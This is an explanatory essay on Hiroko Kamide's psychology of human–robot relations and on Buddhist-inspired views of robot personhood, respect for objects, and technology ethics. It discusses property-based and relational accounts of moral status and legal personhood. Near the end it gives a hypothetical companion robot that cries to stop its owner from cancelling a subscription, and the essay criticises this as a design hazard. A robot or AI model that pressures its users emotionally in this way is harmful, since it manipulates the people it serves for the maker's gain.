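# Hiroko Kamide on Robot Personhood and Respect for Machines

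## Hiroko Kamide's work and the question of robot personhood

Hiroko Kamide is a Japanese social psychologist at Kyoto University who studies how people relate to robots. Much of this work is experiments and surveys done with engineers. Kamide has also written on robot ethics, partly with the roboticist Masahiro Mori, drawing on Buddhist thought. This writing bears on whether people who live with robots owe them anything, and whether the answer depends on a robot being a person.

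Whether anyone owes a robot anything is a separate question from whether a robot is a person. Few people think a dog is a person, but most think its owner owes it food and water. So even if a robot is not a person, it does not follow that nobody owes it anything. That conclusion needs a further argument, and it helps to know the philosophers' terms before looking for one.

### The terms

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. A child who smashes a neighbour's robot dog wrongs the neighbour, but wrongs the robot dog only if it has moral status.

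A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that can do wrong. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent. A care robot that drops the person it is lifting would be a moral agent only if the robot could deserve some of the blame, and not just its maker or operator. A robot that suffered when its owner shut it in a cupboard would be a moral patient, even if nobody could sensibly blame it for anything. Much of robot ethics is about how to get machines to behave well, which is a question about agents, while the question of what people owe a robot is about patients.

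Moral personhood rests on ethical argument, while legal personhood is granted by law. Philosophers often tie moral personhood to capacities such as reason and self-awareness, so it requires more than moral status does. A robot that felt pain but had no self-awareness might have moral status without being a moral person. A parliament could make a delivery robot a legal person, able to own property and be sued as companies can, even if no member believed the robot had an inner life. A robot with a rich inner life could also have no legal standing.

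The last term, anthropomorphism, belongs to psychology. Kamide defines it as attributing intentions, motives or feelings to something that is not human, in a short 2015 essay, *ロボットと人間を考える「わたし」* (roughly, "The 'I' that thinks about robots and humans"). For example, someone who says that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants" to go back to its charger is anthropomorphising it.

Psychologists can use questionnaires to measure how much people anthropomorphize a robot, but not to measure the robot's moral status. If nine in ten people report that a humanoid has feelings, we have learned something about those people. Whether we have also learned something about what they owe the humanoid depends on our theory of moral status, which the survey can't provide. Most of Kamide's data are of this kind, so this limit matters whenever someone cites the psychology to support an ethical claim.

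### From close relationships to robots

Kamide studied at Osaka University from undergraduate level through a doctorate in human sciences, received in 2008, according to Kyoto University's staff profile *Kamide, Hiroko*, updated in October 2026. Kamide's early papers, most of them written with the psychologist Ikuo Daibo, are about human psychology rather than machines. They cover how students see themselves in close relationships, how middle-aged and older people interpret important events in their lives, and which kinds of motivation go with well-being.

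Kamide began working on robots after completing a doctorate. In *One being for two origins*, Kamide told Weng (2016) about collaborating with engineers who wanted to build "human-friendly robots". Kamide's role as a psychologist was to work out how to evaluate humanoids, and then to help develop behaviour that people would find friendly.

Kamide's research on robots also drew on theories about human relationships. According to the self-evaluation maintenance model, a friend's success can hurt more than a stranger's if it is in an area that matters to one's self-image. Kamide and Daibo applied the model to psychological health in 2009, and in 2013 Kamide and three colleagues applied it to people comparing themselves with a humanoid. Another 2013 paper used gaze and distance to examine whether the equilibrium theory of intimacy also fits a person facing a robot. According to that theory, people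 make up for more of one sign of closeness by reducing another, for instance by looking away when somebody stands too near. Work like this assumes that relating to a robot is enough like relating to a person for the theory to be worth trying. That is a fairly modest assumption, and it doesn't require any view about whether there is anything on the robot's side of the relationship.

A more basic problem was that researchers lacked a good way to ask people what they thought of a robot. They borrowed rating scales made for judging other people, as Kamide recalls in the 2015 essay, or they simply asked about whatever interested them. Kamide therefore investigated what ordinary people are judging when they judge a robot, and found three dimensions:

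- familiarity, meaning whether the robot seems approachable or repellent;
- technology, meaning how well and how reliably it works, including how it moves and what it can process;
- humanness, meaning whether it has a humanlike appearance and a humanlike inside, such as a mind or intentions.

Judgments of other people also have three basic dimensions: personal likeability, social desirability and activity, which is how tough and energetic someone seems. Kamide finds likeability almost the same as familiarity, and sees some similarity between trusting a person to keep promises and trusting a machine to function. Humanness has no clear counterpart. People do not normally check whether the person in front of them is human, but they apparently can't help checking with a robot. Kamide's view of robot personhood starts from an interpretation of this difference.

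NII's *kamide Hiroko*, an entry in the National Institute of Informatics' database of publicly funded research, lists Kamide at Osaka University's graduate school of engineering science until 2014. Kamide moved to Tohoku University's institute of electrical communication in 2015, then to an institute for future society at Nagoya University in 2016. At Nagoya, Kamide's research expanded to self-driving cars, older drivers and robots that help people walk. Since 2024 Kamide has been an associate professor in Kyoto University's law faculty, attached to a centre that *上出 寛子*, the Japanese version of the university's profile, identifies as a joint research centre for law and policy. Kamide's teaching there includes a course called "Law and Psychology".

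Kamide is a psychologist of robots in a law faculty, but no title in the publication list indicates a case for robot rights or for making robots legal persons. Kamide may still have a position on legal personhood for robots that the titles don't show.

Philosophy became part of Kamide's work through the Robotics Society of Japan. By 2016 Kamide was in charge of the society's special interest group on philosophy in robotics, whose members came from psychology, philosophy, law, sociology and engineering. Explaining the group's purpose to Weng, Kamide began with problems such as nuclear accidents and the misuse of robots. Psychological evaluation can help make a robot that people accept in daily life, but some terrible events are beyond anyone's control, so the group began to ask what the right approach to new technology is. In Kamide's account, researchers have a responsibility to tell ordinary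 users how to deal with technology so that it stays in harmony with nature and people. Kamide did not raise the question of duties to robots when describing the group.

### Mori, and the works that carry the view

Masahiro Mori is best known for the "uncanny valley", the idea that people warm to robots as the robots look more human, until a close but imperfect likeness repels them. Mori also practises Buddhism and has published several books on what it means for robotics. Kamide told Weng that Mori's way of observing the world is in line with the Buddha's teachings. At the end of the 2015 essay, Kamide suspects that many readers will wonder what on earth the author is talking about, and refers them to one of Mori's books for a more theoretical account.

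Kamide draws on Mori, so other readings of Mori are relevant here. In *AI·佛性·倫理*, a Chinese-language article on AI, Buddha-nature and ethics, Moro (2020) finds that Mori grants robots Buddha-nature, the capacity for awakening, but recognises ethical standing only in humans. If Moro is right, Mori does not infer that robots have moral status from their having Buddha-nature. Kamide uses the same vocabulary, so attributing that inference to Kamide would require finding it in the text.

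The texts that matter most for the ethical view are these.

- 2015, magazine essay. The piece already quoted appeared in *Psychology World*, in a set of articles on robots. It questions the habit of setting robots against humans before asking anything else about them.
- 2016, workshop paper with Mori. "One being for two origins: A necessary awakening for the future of robotics" went to an engineering workshop in Shanghai in July. The title is the pair's English name for a doctrine on which opposites such as good and bad belong to a single whole. They had given a talk in Japanese under much the same title the year before.
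- 2016, interview. Weng, a researcher in robot law, put nine questions to Kamide that December, on subjects including the Shanghai paper, regulation, lethal weapons and whether to teach robots right from wrong.
- 2017, grant report. Kamide (2017), in *Practice of the teaching of the Buddha for robust robots*, reports on a two-year project, with 2.6 million yen of public money, on the manners with which people handle things. The data came from the general public and from practitioners of arts such as tea ceremony, calligraphy and kendo.
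- 2018, book with Mori. The title translates as *Robotics and Buddhism*, and the subtitle promises the limits and possibilities of science in the age of AI.
- 2019, book with the roboticists Tatsuo Arai and Toshio Fukuda. Its title means *Today a Robot Came to My House*, and its subtitle offers a "robot happiness studies" that will bring peace of mind to the future.
- 2024, journal article with Arai. "Human-object interaction, connectedness with nature, and life satisfaction" came out in *Frontiers in Psychology*, with Kamide as lead author. Its subtitle calls it a cross-sectional study, meaning one that collects its data at a single point in time.

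The subtitle of the 2019 book contains a pun on *kōgaku*, the Japanese word for engineering, that reflects the circle Kamide works in. Mori likes to write the word with a different first character, meaning "think", and the book uses one meaning "happiness". All three versions sound the same. Kyoto University lists the two books' titles, publishers and dates but gives no summaries, so the argument has to come mainly from the essay, the interview and the grant report.

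Kamide has also produced several shorter pieces. NII lists an invited talk in Padua in 2014 called "Human-like robots in Japanese culture". Kyoto University also lists "Manners to Things and Anthropomorphism" (2017, with Arai), "Transcending of Dichotomy between Regressing Mind and Progressing Technology" (2018), "Coexistence with technology based on the teaching of the Buddha" (2020) and "Human-Object Interaction Connecting Robots and Humans" (2023). The last of these appeared in a special issue of the Robotics Society's journal on the ethical, legal and social aspects of robots. A 2024 conference paper with Arai has a Japanese title meaning "Robots that promote human learning". The two databases give only titles for all of these, which are limited evidence of their content. Still, how people treat things is a recurring theme in the titles, and the 2024 title refers to learning by humans.

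Some of Kamide's most recent publications are less closely related to personhood than they appear. In *Verification of the factors of individuality through avatar’s speech generation system* (2026), Komai, Uchida and colleagues, including Kamide, built AvatarLLM, which combines a large language model with speech synthesis so that an avatar resembling a real person can keep talking in character when no operator is controlling it. They then examined what makes people perceive individuality in the avatar. That individuality belongs to the person the avatar copies. Even a very good reproduction of someone's way of speaking would leave open the question of the avatar's own moral status.

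Keywords for two of the grants could be misread in a similar way. Kamide is taking part in a project on conversational robots, led by the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, that began in April 2026. Kyoto University lists *jinkaku*, which can mean either personality or personhood, among the project's keywords, but the English title refers to "personality emulation", which suggests that personality is meant. An earlier grant that Kamide led, on privacy in an information society, has "human dignity" among its keywords, alongside "robot" and "anthropomorphism", but this refers to the dignity of humans, not robots. Kamide's own current grant, which runs to March 2029, is for a model of how humans and robots can live together that takes cultural diversity into account.

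## Whether a robot can be a person

In the 2015 essay, Kamide starts from the common-sense opinion that treating a robot as a human being is odd, and asks whether this opinion isn't a bit odd itself. Kamide also finds the questions "Can a robot have a mind?" and "Can a robot be a friend?" odd. Kamide expects most readers to disagree, to think that a robot is a machine and so can't become human, and to pity anyone who has only a robot to talk to.

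Kamide doesn't number the steps of the argument, but there are four:

1. People can't help comparing robots with humans.
2. So when they ask whether a robot can have a mind, they have usually assumed a boundary between robots and humans already, and have forgotten assuming it.
3. Asking such questions again and again, without noticing the assumption, helps to widen the gap between humans and robots.
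4. People also assume a boundary between robots and all other objects, because they think of a robot as a special machine, and it isn't clear that anyone needs this boundary.

Kamide then returns to whether a robot can become human, and says only that it may or may not. Answering the question requires defining "human", which is hard, and Kamide wonders whether psychology has even managed to define "mind". Kamide therefore doesn't claim that robots will be human once people treat them as human, but warns that if people keep setting humans against robots without noticing it, a robot will never become a human, a friend or a teacher.

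The essay is about *ningen*, human beings, and not about persons in the philosophers' sense. If a moral person is anything with reason and self-awareness, only part of Kamide's doubt carries over to personhood. We don't need to define "human" to ask whether a robot is a person in this sense, but we do need some idea of what a mind is.

### Do people always compare robots with humans?

Most of the evidence for this comes from Kamide's own research. In *Development of a psychological scale for general impressions of humanoid*, Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues (2013) asked 919 people in Japan to describe 11 humanoid robots in their own words. They grouped the descriptions, turned them into questionnaire items, and had 2,624 people rate the robots on those items. Factor analysis, which finds items whose ratings rise and fall together, gave nine factors: familiarity, repulsion, performance, utility,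 motion, sound, voice, humanness and agency. In the essay, Kamide arranges these nine around the three dimensions of familiarity, technology and humanness.

The free descriptions are the most convincing part, because the items about humanness came from what ordinary people wrote. But all 11 robots were humanoids, and people readily compare a machine with a head and two arms to a human. Even among humanoids, the result may depend on the robot. Kamide's first scale of this kind used a single humanoid, HRP-2, and its five dimensions were familiarity, utility, motion, controllability and toughness, with none for humanness.

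Kamide finds no counterpart to humanness in how people judge each other, but this contrast is also weaker than it looks. Factor analysis can only find dimensions on which the things being rated differ. Humanoids differ a lot in how human they seem, but in a study of people everyone is human, so a humanness factor could not show up even if the raters were always checking for humanness. A questionnaire also can't show that a comparison is automatic, since people have time to think while filling it in.

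Newer research suggests that the two kinds of judgment are more closely related. Neuroscience News' *What Makes Robots Feel Human?* summarises work on a scale with four qualities: appearance, emotional capacity, social intelligence and self-understanding. The scale's developers concluded that people evaluate robots much as they evaluate humans, by combining physical and social traits.

Still, people do seem to compare humanoids, at least, with humans, and the comparison affects whether they want the robot around. *Relationship between familiarity and humanness of robots* (Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues, 2014) analysed ratings of 11 humanoids by 2,624 people aged from their teens to their seventies. People found rounded, robot-like machines more familiar but less human than mechanical-looking ones. They found most fully human-looking androids more familiar than partly humanlike robots, but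 one android scored high on humanness and low on familiarity. The researchers take repulsion to reflect how people value the existence of humanoids at all, and unlike familiarity, it rose steadily with humanness. If people have drawn a line between humans and robots, one would expect roughly this pattern as a robot approaches it.

Kamide, Eyssel and Arai (2013), in *Psychological Anthropomorphism of Robots*, looked directly at whether people think robots have minds. They showed photographs online to 1,200 Japanese adults, none of whom worked in engineering. The photographs showed six robots, ranging from the plainly mechanical ASTERISK to two Geminoids (androids copied from real people), and the two people the Geminoids were copied from. For each of these eight targets, 150 participants rated how capable it was of 18 things, such as planning, remembering, feeling pain and feeling pride, and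 how well 20 personality traits described it.

Earlier Western research had found two dimensions of mind: agency, the capacity to plan and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel. In the Japanese data, experience split into two groups, one containing fear, pain, hunger, rage and embarrassment, and the other containing consciousness, desire, pride and personality. Personality traits also split into positive and negative sets. Kamide and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist society first sort newcomers into acceptable and unacceptable, but this is a guess, because they had no Western sample for comparison. People generally attributed rather little mind to the targets, which may be partly because the targets were shown in photographs and couldn't talk or move.

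The split supports Kamide's remark about defining the mind. People asked whether a robot has a mind seem to be answering at least three questions, and the answer to each could be different. The split also suggests an approach that Kamide doesn't take in the essay. If "mind" is too vague, we can ask the narrower question of whether a robot feels pain, which may be the part of having a mind that matters most for what we owe it.

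### Does the habit spoil the question?

Even if people can't help comparing robots with humans, that doesn't make it wrong to ask whether a robot has a mind. Parents can't help comparing a second child with the first, and the comparison may make them wonder whether the second child is deaf. That question has an answer, whatever made them ask it. A bias can explain why people ask a question, and it's a good reason to check their answers carefully, but it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

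Kamide may not disagree. In the essay, she explicitly denies that the habit is bad and asks only that people look at how they have framed their questions. Read this way, the argument is sensible advice, but it doesn't support anything stronger, such as the claim that robot minds are a pseudo-problem.

Someone who asks "Can a robot have a mind?" assumes that robots differ from humans in some way, but not that they lack minds, since that is the question. Similarly, someone who asks whether an octopus feels pain assumes that octopuses aren't human, which is true and does the octopus no harm. Kamide's worry about the assumed boundary applies better to people who ask whether a robot can have a mind and mean "surely it can't".

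The third step is the causal claim that repeating the question widens the gap. Kamide offers it tentatively and cites no experiment. Researchers could test it, for example, by having some people debate robot minds for a few weeks and then measuring how different from humans they think robots are. The history of animal ethics suggests the opposite. *Should Robots Have Standing?* (Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, 2022) traces many animal welfare laws to Jeremy Bentham's proposal to ask whether a being can suffer, rather than whether it can reason or talk. Bentham's question assumes a difference between humans and animals as much as the robot question assumes one between humans and robots, but asking it brought animals more protection.

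Kamide also brings in dehumanisation, the tendency to see some people as less than human. Psychologists have found that people judge members of other groups to be less human than members of their own, so we can't claim that we always treat humans as human. Kamide concedes that the parallel with robots is imperfect, because someone who shouts "you're not human!" in a rage doesn't really believe that the other person is an alien. Dehumanisation is a matter of degree, while most people think robots differ from humans in kind.

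This helps the argument in one way, by showing that how human someone seems to us is a poor guide to what they are, which is a good reason to distrust our first impressions of robots. But I think it hurts the argument more than it helps. We call dehumanisation a terrible mistake because its victims were human all along, whatever anybody thought of them. That only makes sense if there is a fact for people to get wrong. If the boundary around humanity were just a habit of the observer, we'd have no grounds for saying that people who dehumanised their neighbours had drawn it in the wrong place. Kamide never claims that the boundary is only a habit, but a reader who wants to take the essay that far has to answer this objection.

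The essay pays less attention to the boundary between robots and other objects. Kamide observes that a robot in pieces is only a pile of parts, and apologises to the engineers for saying so. This alone proves little, because a brain in pieces is only a pile of cells. Kamide admits that robots contain remarkable technology, but doubts that this is a reason to set them apart from the other things we handle. The examples that follow, a torn paper screen and the idea that objects have Buddha-nature, are about how to treat things in general.

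Kamide wants people to question both the line between robots and humans and the line between robots and objects. Removing the first seems to raise the robot's status, but removing the second seems to lower it to that of any other object, so the essay is not arguing that robots should rank higher. Kamide suggests that a robot may be neither above nor below a human, and perhaps not a special machine either.

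### Properties or relationships

On the property view, moral status depends on what a being is like, so we have to ask whether a robot has a mind. The properties usually proposed are consciousness and the ability to suffer. The view explains why we have moral obligations to a dog but not to a stone, and why slaveholders were wrong about the people they enslaved.

The main objection is that we may never know whether a robot has the property. Shimizu (2025), in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* (roughly, "Is a robot a person, a thing, or something else?"), reviews a book by the American philosopher David Gunkel, who divides this difficulty into three. First, people don't agree on which properties make something a person or a thing. Second, nobody knows how to detect those properties from outside. Third, somebody has to decide, usually somebody with power, and such people have excluded women and slaves in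 the past. Kamide's point about definitions is close to the first.

A defender of the property view can accept all this and still hold that there is a fact about whether the robot suffers. Doctors once disagreed about whether newborn babies felt pain, but the babies' pain did not depend on how that disagreement was resolved. Not knowing whether the robot suffers is a reason for caution or more research. It is also a serious practical problem, because a theory is of little use to a robot's owner if it doesn't help them decide how to treat the robot.

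Gunkel and the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh therefore start from relationships. Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (roughly, "Recent debates on the moral status of robots"), sets out Coeckelbergh's reasoning. We never observe another person's mind, only how they look and behave, and we don't ask our friends to prove they are conscious before we treat them decently. So we shouldn't demand that proof from robots either, and should look at how a robot appears to the people who deal with it. Gunkel goes further, drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. According to Shimizu, Gunkel argues that we first respond to something as a being that matters, and only afterwards point to its properties to justify the response.

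Some Japanese philosophers hold similar views. Inohara quotes Shozo Omori, who wrote in 1981 that trees, stones, humans and robots come to have minds, or not, through how one lives with them, and that none of them has or lacks a mind in itself. Nemura (2023), in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* (roughly, "Where is robot ethics heading?"), concludes that interaction between living and non-living things produces both moral agents and moral patients, and that neither has a fixed underlying substance.

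People relate to the same robot in different ways, which is a problem for the relational view. One owner might talk to it every evening while another kicks it. If the relationship determines the robot's status, it is hard to say that the owner who kicks it is making a mistake. Inohara finds nothing in the approach that determines whose experience should count. The same problem is much worse when the view is applied to people, because it has to explain why a person whom everybody despises still has full moral status.

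According to Shimizu, Gunkel replies that relativism can mean that people keep building and revising their standards, differently in different cultures, and needn't mean "anything goes". This may fairly describe how moral standards develop, but it doesn't explain which revisions are improvements. Another critic, Henrik Skaug Sætra, objects that how we relate to a robot already depends on its properties, such as whether it can talk. Gunkel accepts this and insists only that the response comes first and the properties later.

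Shimizu suggests that Gunkel could be describing how moral concern arises, without claiming that relationships ought to fix anyone's status. A relationship with a robot could then create a demand only on the person in it. Shimizu tests this with the case of someone who wants to save a familiar robot and let a stranger die. The relationship explains the wish, but the stranger is conscious and the rescuer believes the robot isn't. Shimizu leaves open how these two considerations combine. Most people would say the rescuer should save the stranger, and it's difficult to explain why without mentioning consciousness. A purely descriptive reading may not fit Gunkel anyway. Tachibana (2023) points out in a conference paper on Gunkel's use of Levinas that Gunkel asks both how we can respond to social robots and how we should.

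Kamide sounds closer to the relational side, because the essay is about how people deal with robots and not about what is inside them. But Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want to explain how a robot could come to matter morally, and Kamide makes no such claim in the essay. Kamide hopes instead that people will learn about themselves through making and operating robots. Kamide also questions whether robots are so special at all, whereas Gunkel thinks they are important because they don't fit the old division into persons and things.

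### One robot or many copies

Suppose a family has lived with a robot for six years, and the maker offers to replace it with a new unit that has the same software and memories. Kamide doesn't discuss copies in the essay, so any answer on Kamide's behalf is an inference. The essay better supports seeing the robot as an individual than as something replaceable like a kettle, even if a robot isn't a special machine. Kamide cares about what people learn from their dealings with a thing, and the family has dealt with this unit, including its scratches and the repair they did themselves. On this reading, the robot's history with the family makes it an individual, much as an old teacup can be, and gives the family a reason to keep it, though it doesn't give the robot a right to be kept.

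The property view has a different difficulty with copies. On this view, two identical units have the same moral status because they have the same abilities. But if both run the same program and can suffer, it isn't obvious whether they count as one moral patient or two, or whether anyone dies when the owner erases one of them. Humans don't raise this problem because each of us has one body and can't be restored from a backup.

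The law also depends on being able to count individuals. Inohara notes that the legal scholar Takehiro Ohya sees AI systems' possible lack of human vulnerability and of individuality as the two main obstacles to giving them legal rights. To fine or punish a robot, a court has to know which robot it is dealing with, and the robot must not be able to escape the penalty by moving to another machine.

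### Legal personhood

A legislature doesn't have to settle any of this before it makes robots legal persons. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, points out that states have already given legal personality to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, and could do the same for AI systems. The most common argument for doing so is that when an autonomous machine causes harm, the victim needs someone to sue. Chesterman replies that people often overstate this gap in responsibility, and that filling it with an electronic person would give companies an incentive to shift their risks onto the machine. A robot also needs property before it can pay damages, so somebody would have to fund it.

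Tatsuhiko Inatani, a professor of criminal law at Kyoto University who leads a project Kamide works on, rejects the usual terms of this debate in *Legal Being* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on human–robot interaction. The publisher's page names Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo, who are editors of the handbook, but Kyoto University's *Inatani, Tatsuhiko* lists the chapter among Inatani's publications. He also gave a talk with the same title in December 2023.

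In the chapter's summary, Inatani objects that people who want legal personality for robots still rely on the "humanism" that caused the law's problems with complex technology. Inatani proposes a new concept, the "legal being", and a system for assigning liability strategically when humans and robots interact in complicated ways.

In an earlier article, *人・法・ロボット* ("Human-Law-Robot"), Inatani (2023) argues that modern law assumes an idealised individual who reasons correctly and chooses freely. But cognitive science has shown that people make systematic errors, and machines influence many of their decisions. When the whole system made a mistake likely, punishing one person for it may do nothing to prevent the next one. Inatani also denies that autonomous robots must remain tools under human rule. People and robots could accompany and influence each other as people and dogs do. But Inatani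 judges this relationship by whether it helps people live better, so the article does not argue for protecting robots for their own sake.

Inatani and Kamide both distrust a debate that begins by setting humans against machines. They have also appeared together at several events, including a 2024 workshop on AI and criminal law and a 2025 session on interaction between humans and non-humans. Working together is weak evidence that they agree on a legal theory, though, and neither the essay nor the event listings show Kamide endorsing the idea of a legal being.

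## What respect for a robot means

Near the end of the 2015 essay, Kamide suggests that people need to work out their *sahō* toward robots. The word means manners or etiquette, including set procedures like those a tea ceremony student learns for picking up a bowl and turning it the right way. Kamide's "manners toward things" are careful ways of handling objects. Respect for a robot then consists mostly of what people do with it and how much attention they pay to it, and they can start without deciding whether it is a person.

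Kamide also claims that putting your manners toward things in order helps to put your mind in order, and uses the same verb, *totonoeru*, for both.

### The torn screen

Kamide's example is a *shōji*, a sliding screen with translucent paper on a wooden frame. The paper tears easily. The owner pastes a maple leaf over the hole instead of replacing the screen straight away, and goes on using it with its new design. According to Kamide, the damaged screen already had the potential to be a different screen, and what mattered was whether anybody could notice this.

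The leaf benefits the owner, not the screen, since a screen doesn't benefit from being whole. The owner gets a prettier screen and perhaps a habit of looking at broken things for longer before throwing them away. This is how a thing can be a teacher in Kamide's sense. The owner learns from dealing with the screen even though the screen has no knowledge to pass on, and a less attentive owner might learn nothing from it.

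Kamide doesn't say what the maple leaf would be for a robot. Suppose a family's robot carries tea to the grandmother until the motor in its arm fails. The family could replace the robot, or they could notice that it can still talk and follow her round the garden, and let it do that while a grandchild carries the tea. They may then discover that she prefers this arrangement, which they wouldn't have learned if the arm had kept working.

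The comparison has limits. A torn screen is harmless, but patching a robot's failing brakes with whatever is at hand would be reckless. Kamide only describes putting off the replacement, so someone could presumably have good manners toward a machine and still scrap it. Many robots also depend on their maker's servers, and the owner's care won't help if the company switches those off.

Mori, who founded a robot-building contest for students at Japan's technical colleges, gives a more direct example of a robot as a teacher. Moro quotes a 2013 book in which Mori argues that robots help children grow, so people should regard them as honoured teachers and not look down on them. A student whose robot keeps dropping the ball has to find out why, and may learn that they were wrong about something they had been sure of.

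### Sensing Buddha-nature in a robot

Kamide connects learning from things with the Buddhist idea that things also have Buddha-nature. The essay calls for more work on the kind of human awareness that could sense Buddha-nature in robots.

Mori attributes Buddha-nature to plants, stones and robots, which would surprise many Buddhists. Moro explains that Buddhists ordinarily attribute it to sentient beings, which include animals but not plants, and that one school, Hossō, denies it even to some sentient beings. He compares Mori's broad reading with that of Nikkyō Niwano, who founded the lay Buddhist movement Risshō Kōseikai, and considers it a modern development, not a view common to all Buddhists. Frederik Schodt, who first interviewed Mori in 1986, recalls in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* (2020) that Mori came to Buddhism through robotics, after finding that he had to understand how the parts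 of a human body relate to the whole body and to the universe.

In the 2018 book with Kamide, Mori tells of an old monk who thought robots were the enemies of humanity until Mori remarked that they have no *bonnō*, the cravings and delusions that keep people from awakening. Mori repeated the story to his own Zen teacher, who was surprised that the monk hadn't already known this. The teacher explained that tools show their Buddha-nature completely and that only humans are lost. On this view, someone who senses a robot's Buddha-nature apparently sees a thing without cravings, rather than a hidden mind, and notices the contrast with themselves.

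Moro uses this contrast to conclude that Mori gives ethical standing only to humans. If only humans have cravings, only humans need to train, and people respect robots for the sake of their own training. Moro also finds it hard to see how Mori's attitude to a robot could differ from his attitude to a stone. Mori told an interviewer in 2018 that objects and humans both have dignity, but this would answer Moro only if the dignity of objects required people to do something that their own training didn't.

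People can take up manners toward things in order to improve themselves and still give those things their full attention, and it's reasonable to call that respect. The practice only works if they pay attention, since somebody who picks up a tea bowl while thinking about their own spiritual progress is likely to handle it badly. But it doesn't follow that the bowl, or the robot, has any claim on the people who respect it.

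### Good, bad and muki

The other half of Kamide's view is about what makes technology good or bad. When Weng asked about this in the 2016 interview, Kamide began with a "theory of the three aspects", which are good, bad and *muki*. *Muki* (*avyakata* in early Buddhist texts) means neither good nor bad, and Kamide applies the term to technology.

Whether a robot that lifts patients out of bed is good or bad depends on how people use it. It becomes good when a nurse uses it to move someone safely, and bad when somebody uses it carelessly and a patient falls. People then attribute that goodness or badness to the machine rather than to their use of it.

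In line with the doctrine of one being for two origins, Kamide adds that good and bad depend on each other, so there would be no good without bad. Mori made a similar point in the 1974 book *The Buddha in the Robot*, complaining that people see only the front of things, assume nothing else exists, and act on this partial view.

Kamide therefore concludes that regulators misunderstand their task if they expect to remove the bad from a technology and keep the good. Both come from the same *muki*, and the more good qualities a robot has, the stronger its bad qualities will be if the good turns into bad. Sharpness, for example, lets a scalpel save lives and a dagger kill. The outcome depends on the user's state of mind. People who are mentally prepared can treat the *muki* as good, but it turns bad in the hands of people who aren't.

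Seeing this takes what Kamide calls wisdom, as opposed to knowledge. Knowledge divides things into ever finer categories, while wisdom finds the meaning in different things and unites them. Schools teach knowledge but rarely teach wisdom explicitly, so people keep asking questions that set one thing against another. For example, people often ask whether robots and AI will take human jobs. In the conference talk *Coexistence with technology based on the teaching of the Buddha*, Kamide (2020) asks whether the "technologies vs humans" framing behind this question is inevitable, which is the same worry about boundaries that the essay raises.

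### Can regulation remove only the bad?

Kamide's claim that there is no good without bad might be about concepts. Perhaps nobody would call a robot "safe" if nothing were dangerous. But this needn't trouble a regulator, because if robots never dropped patients, the patients would be unhurt even if people stopped remarking on how safe the robots were.

The idea is more interesting as a claim about causes, and here Kamide is right that the benefit and the danger come from the same power. A robot strong enough to lift a person is strong enough to crush one, and if a regulator halves its maximum force, it may no longer be able to lift anyone.

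Kamide's conclusion holds only for harms that come from the same feature as the benefits, and many don't. A gap in the robot's elbow that traps fingers doesn't help it lift, so a rule that makes manufacturers cover the gap prevents injuries at little cost. Similarly, cars kept running after governments banned lead in petrol. Even when a harm and a benefit come from the same feature, regulators usually aim to reduce the harm rather than eliminate it.

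The scalpel example helps the case for regulation. Hospitals keep their scalpels sharp, but they sterilise them and count them before closing the patient up, and the law allows only qualified people to operate. These are all rules about use, and Kamide holds that good and bad lie in how a thing is used. The doctrine therefore gives some support to regulating how people use a technology before restricting the technology itself, but it's a poor argument against regulation in general.

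The dagger is a harder case for Kamide because, unlike a scalpel, it is made for stabbing. Sharpness may be *muki*, but a smith who makes a dagger has already decided much about how people will use it.

When Weng asked whether lethal robots should be banned, Kamide answered neither yes nor no. Kamide said the problem lies with us, who raise such dualistic questions, and that "our minds are double edged", not robotics.

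Even if that's true, a ban on lethal robots would still be a rule about what people may build, sell and launch. If people's minds are as unreliable as Kamide thinks, that looks like a reason to have such a rule. Governments can't avoid the question by calling it dualistic, because if they don't decide, people will keep building the weapons under existing rules. The people a weapon threatens can't change the state of mind of whoever launches it.

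### Right and wrong without absolute standards

When Weng also asked about teaching robots right from wrong, Kamide replied that there are no absolute standards and that right and wrong always depend on who is judging. In Kamide's view, ethical robots needn't be a problem as long as people accept that their own view of the world is subjective, but they will be one if people think right and wrong exist independently of human judgment.

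This contains sensible advice. A care robot might, for example, tell a woman whenever her father has been drinking. The engineers who programmed it to do so put her peace of mind above his privacy, and it's better if they know that they made a choice rather than simply installing "ethics". Engineers in another country, or the father himself, might have chosen differently.

Taken literally, though, the claim undermines some of Kamide's other views, including that roboticists have a responsibility to stop people using technology in bad ways. If a man uses a robot to spy on his former wife and sees nothing wrong with it, what makes this a bad use? Kamide could answer that some standards are better than others even if none is absolute, as many philosophers believe. But Kamide doesn't explain in the interview what makes some standards better, and without that explanation it's unclear what it means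 to refine somebody's mindset.

### Does the doctrine excuse designers?

A manufacturer could use the claim that technology is neither good nor bad to blame the customer's mindset when a robot hurts someone.

Kamide rejects this. She says in the interview that people in robotics are responsible for making sure that technology isn't used badly, and that they have to establish methods of using robots and work to refine users' mindsets. Most manufacturers would not accept responsibility for how their customers think.

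So the doctrine doesn't excuse designers, but I think Kamide's reply leaves out the most important part of their job. Both tasks are about what users do with the robot. Suppose a companion robot cries when its owner tries to cancel the subscription. A user with a well-prepared mind may ignore the crying, but the obvious remedy is for the company to remove that feature. Safety engineers generally try to remove a hazard before they rely on training, because tired people forget what they have learned. Training also does little about people who want to cause harm.

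Kamide later sat on the Robotics Society of Japan's committee on robot law and ethics, which Inatani chaired. The committee discussed this missing part, and Inatani and Asada (2021) summarise its meetings in *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (its 2020 report). After a session on a fatal Tesla crash, Inatani noted that engineers need to practise the ethical and democratic design that the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek and others advocate. He also wanted to combine soft law, such as technical standards, with political responsibility for companies.

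Asada and Yuji Kawai reported, at a conference session they organised, how members of the public assign responsibility for an accident. People held the robot less responsible than its user or maker, and they tended to want the maker to apologise and explain more than to be punished. This is at least compatible with Kamide's view that the good and bad come from humans. The report lists Kamide as a member but doesn't record Kamide's opinion on any of it.

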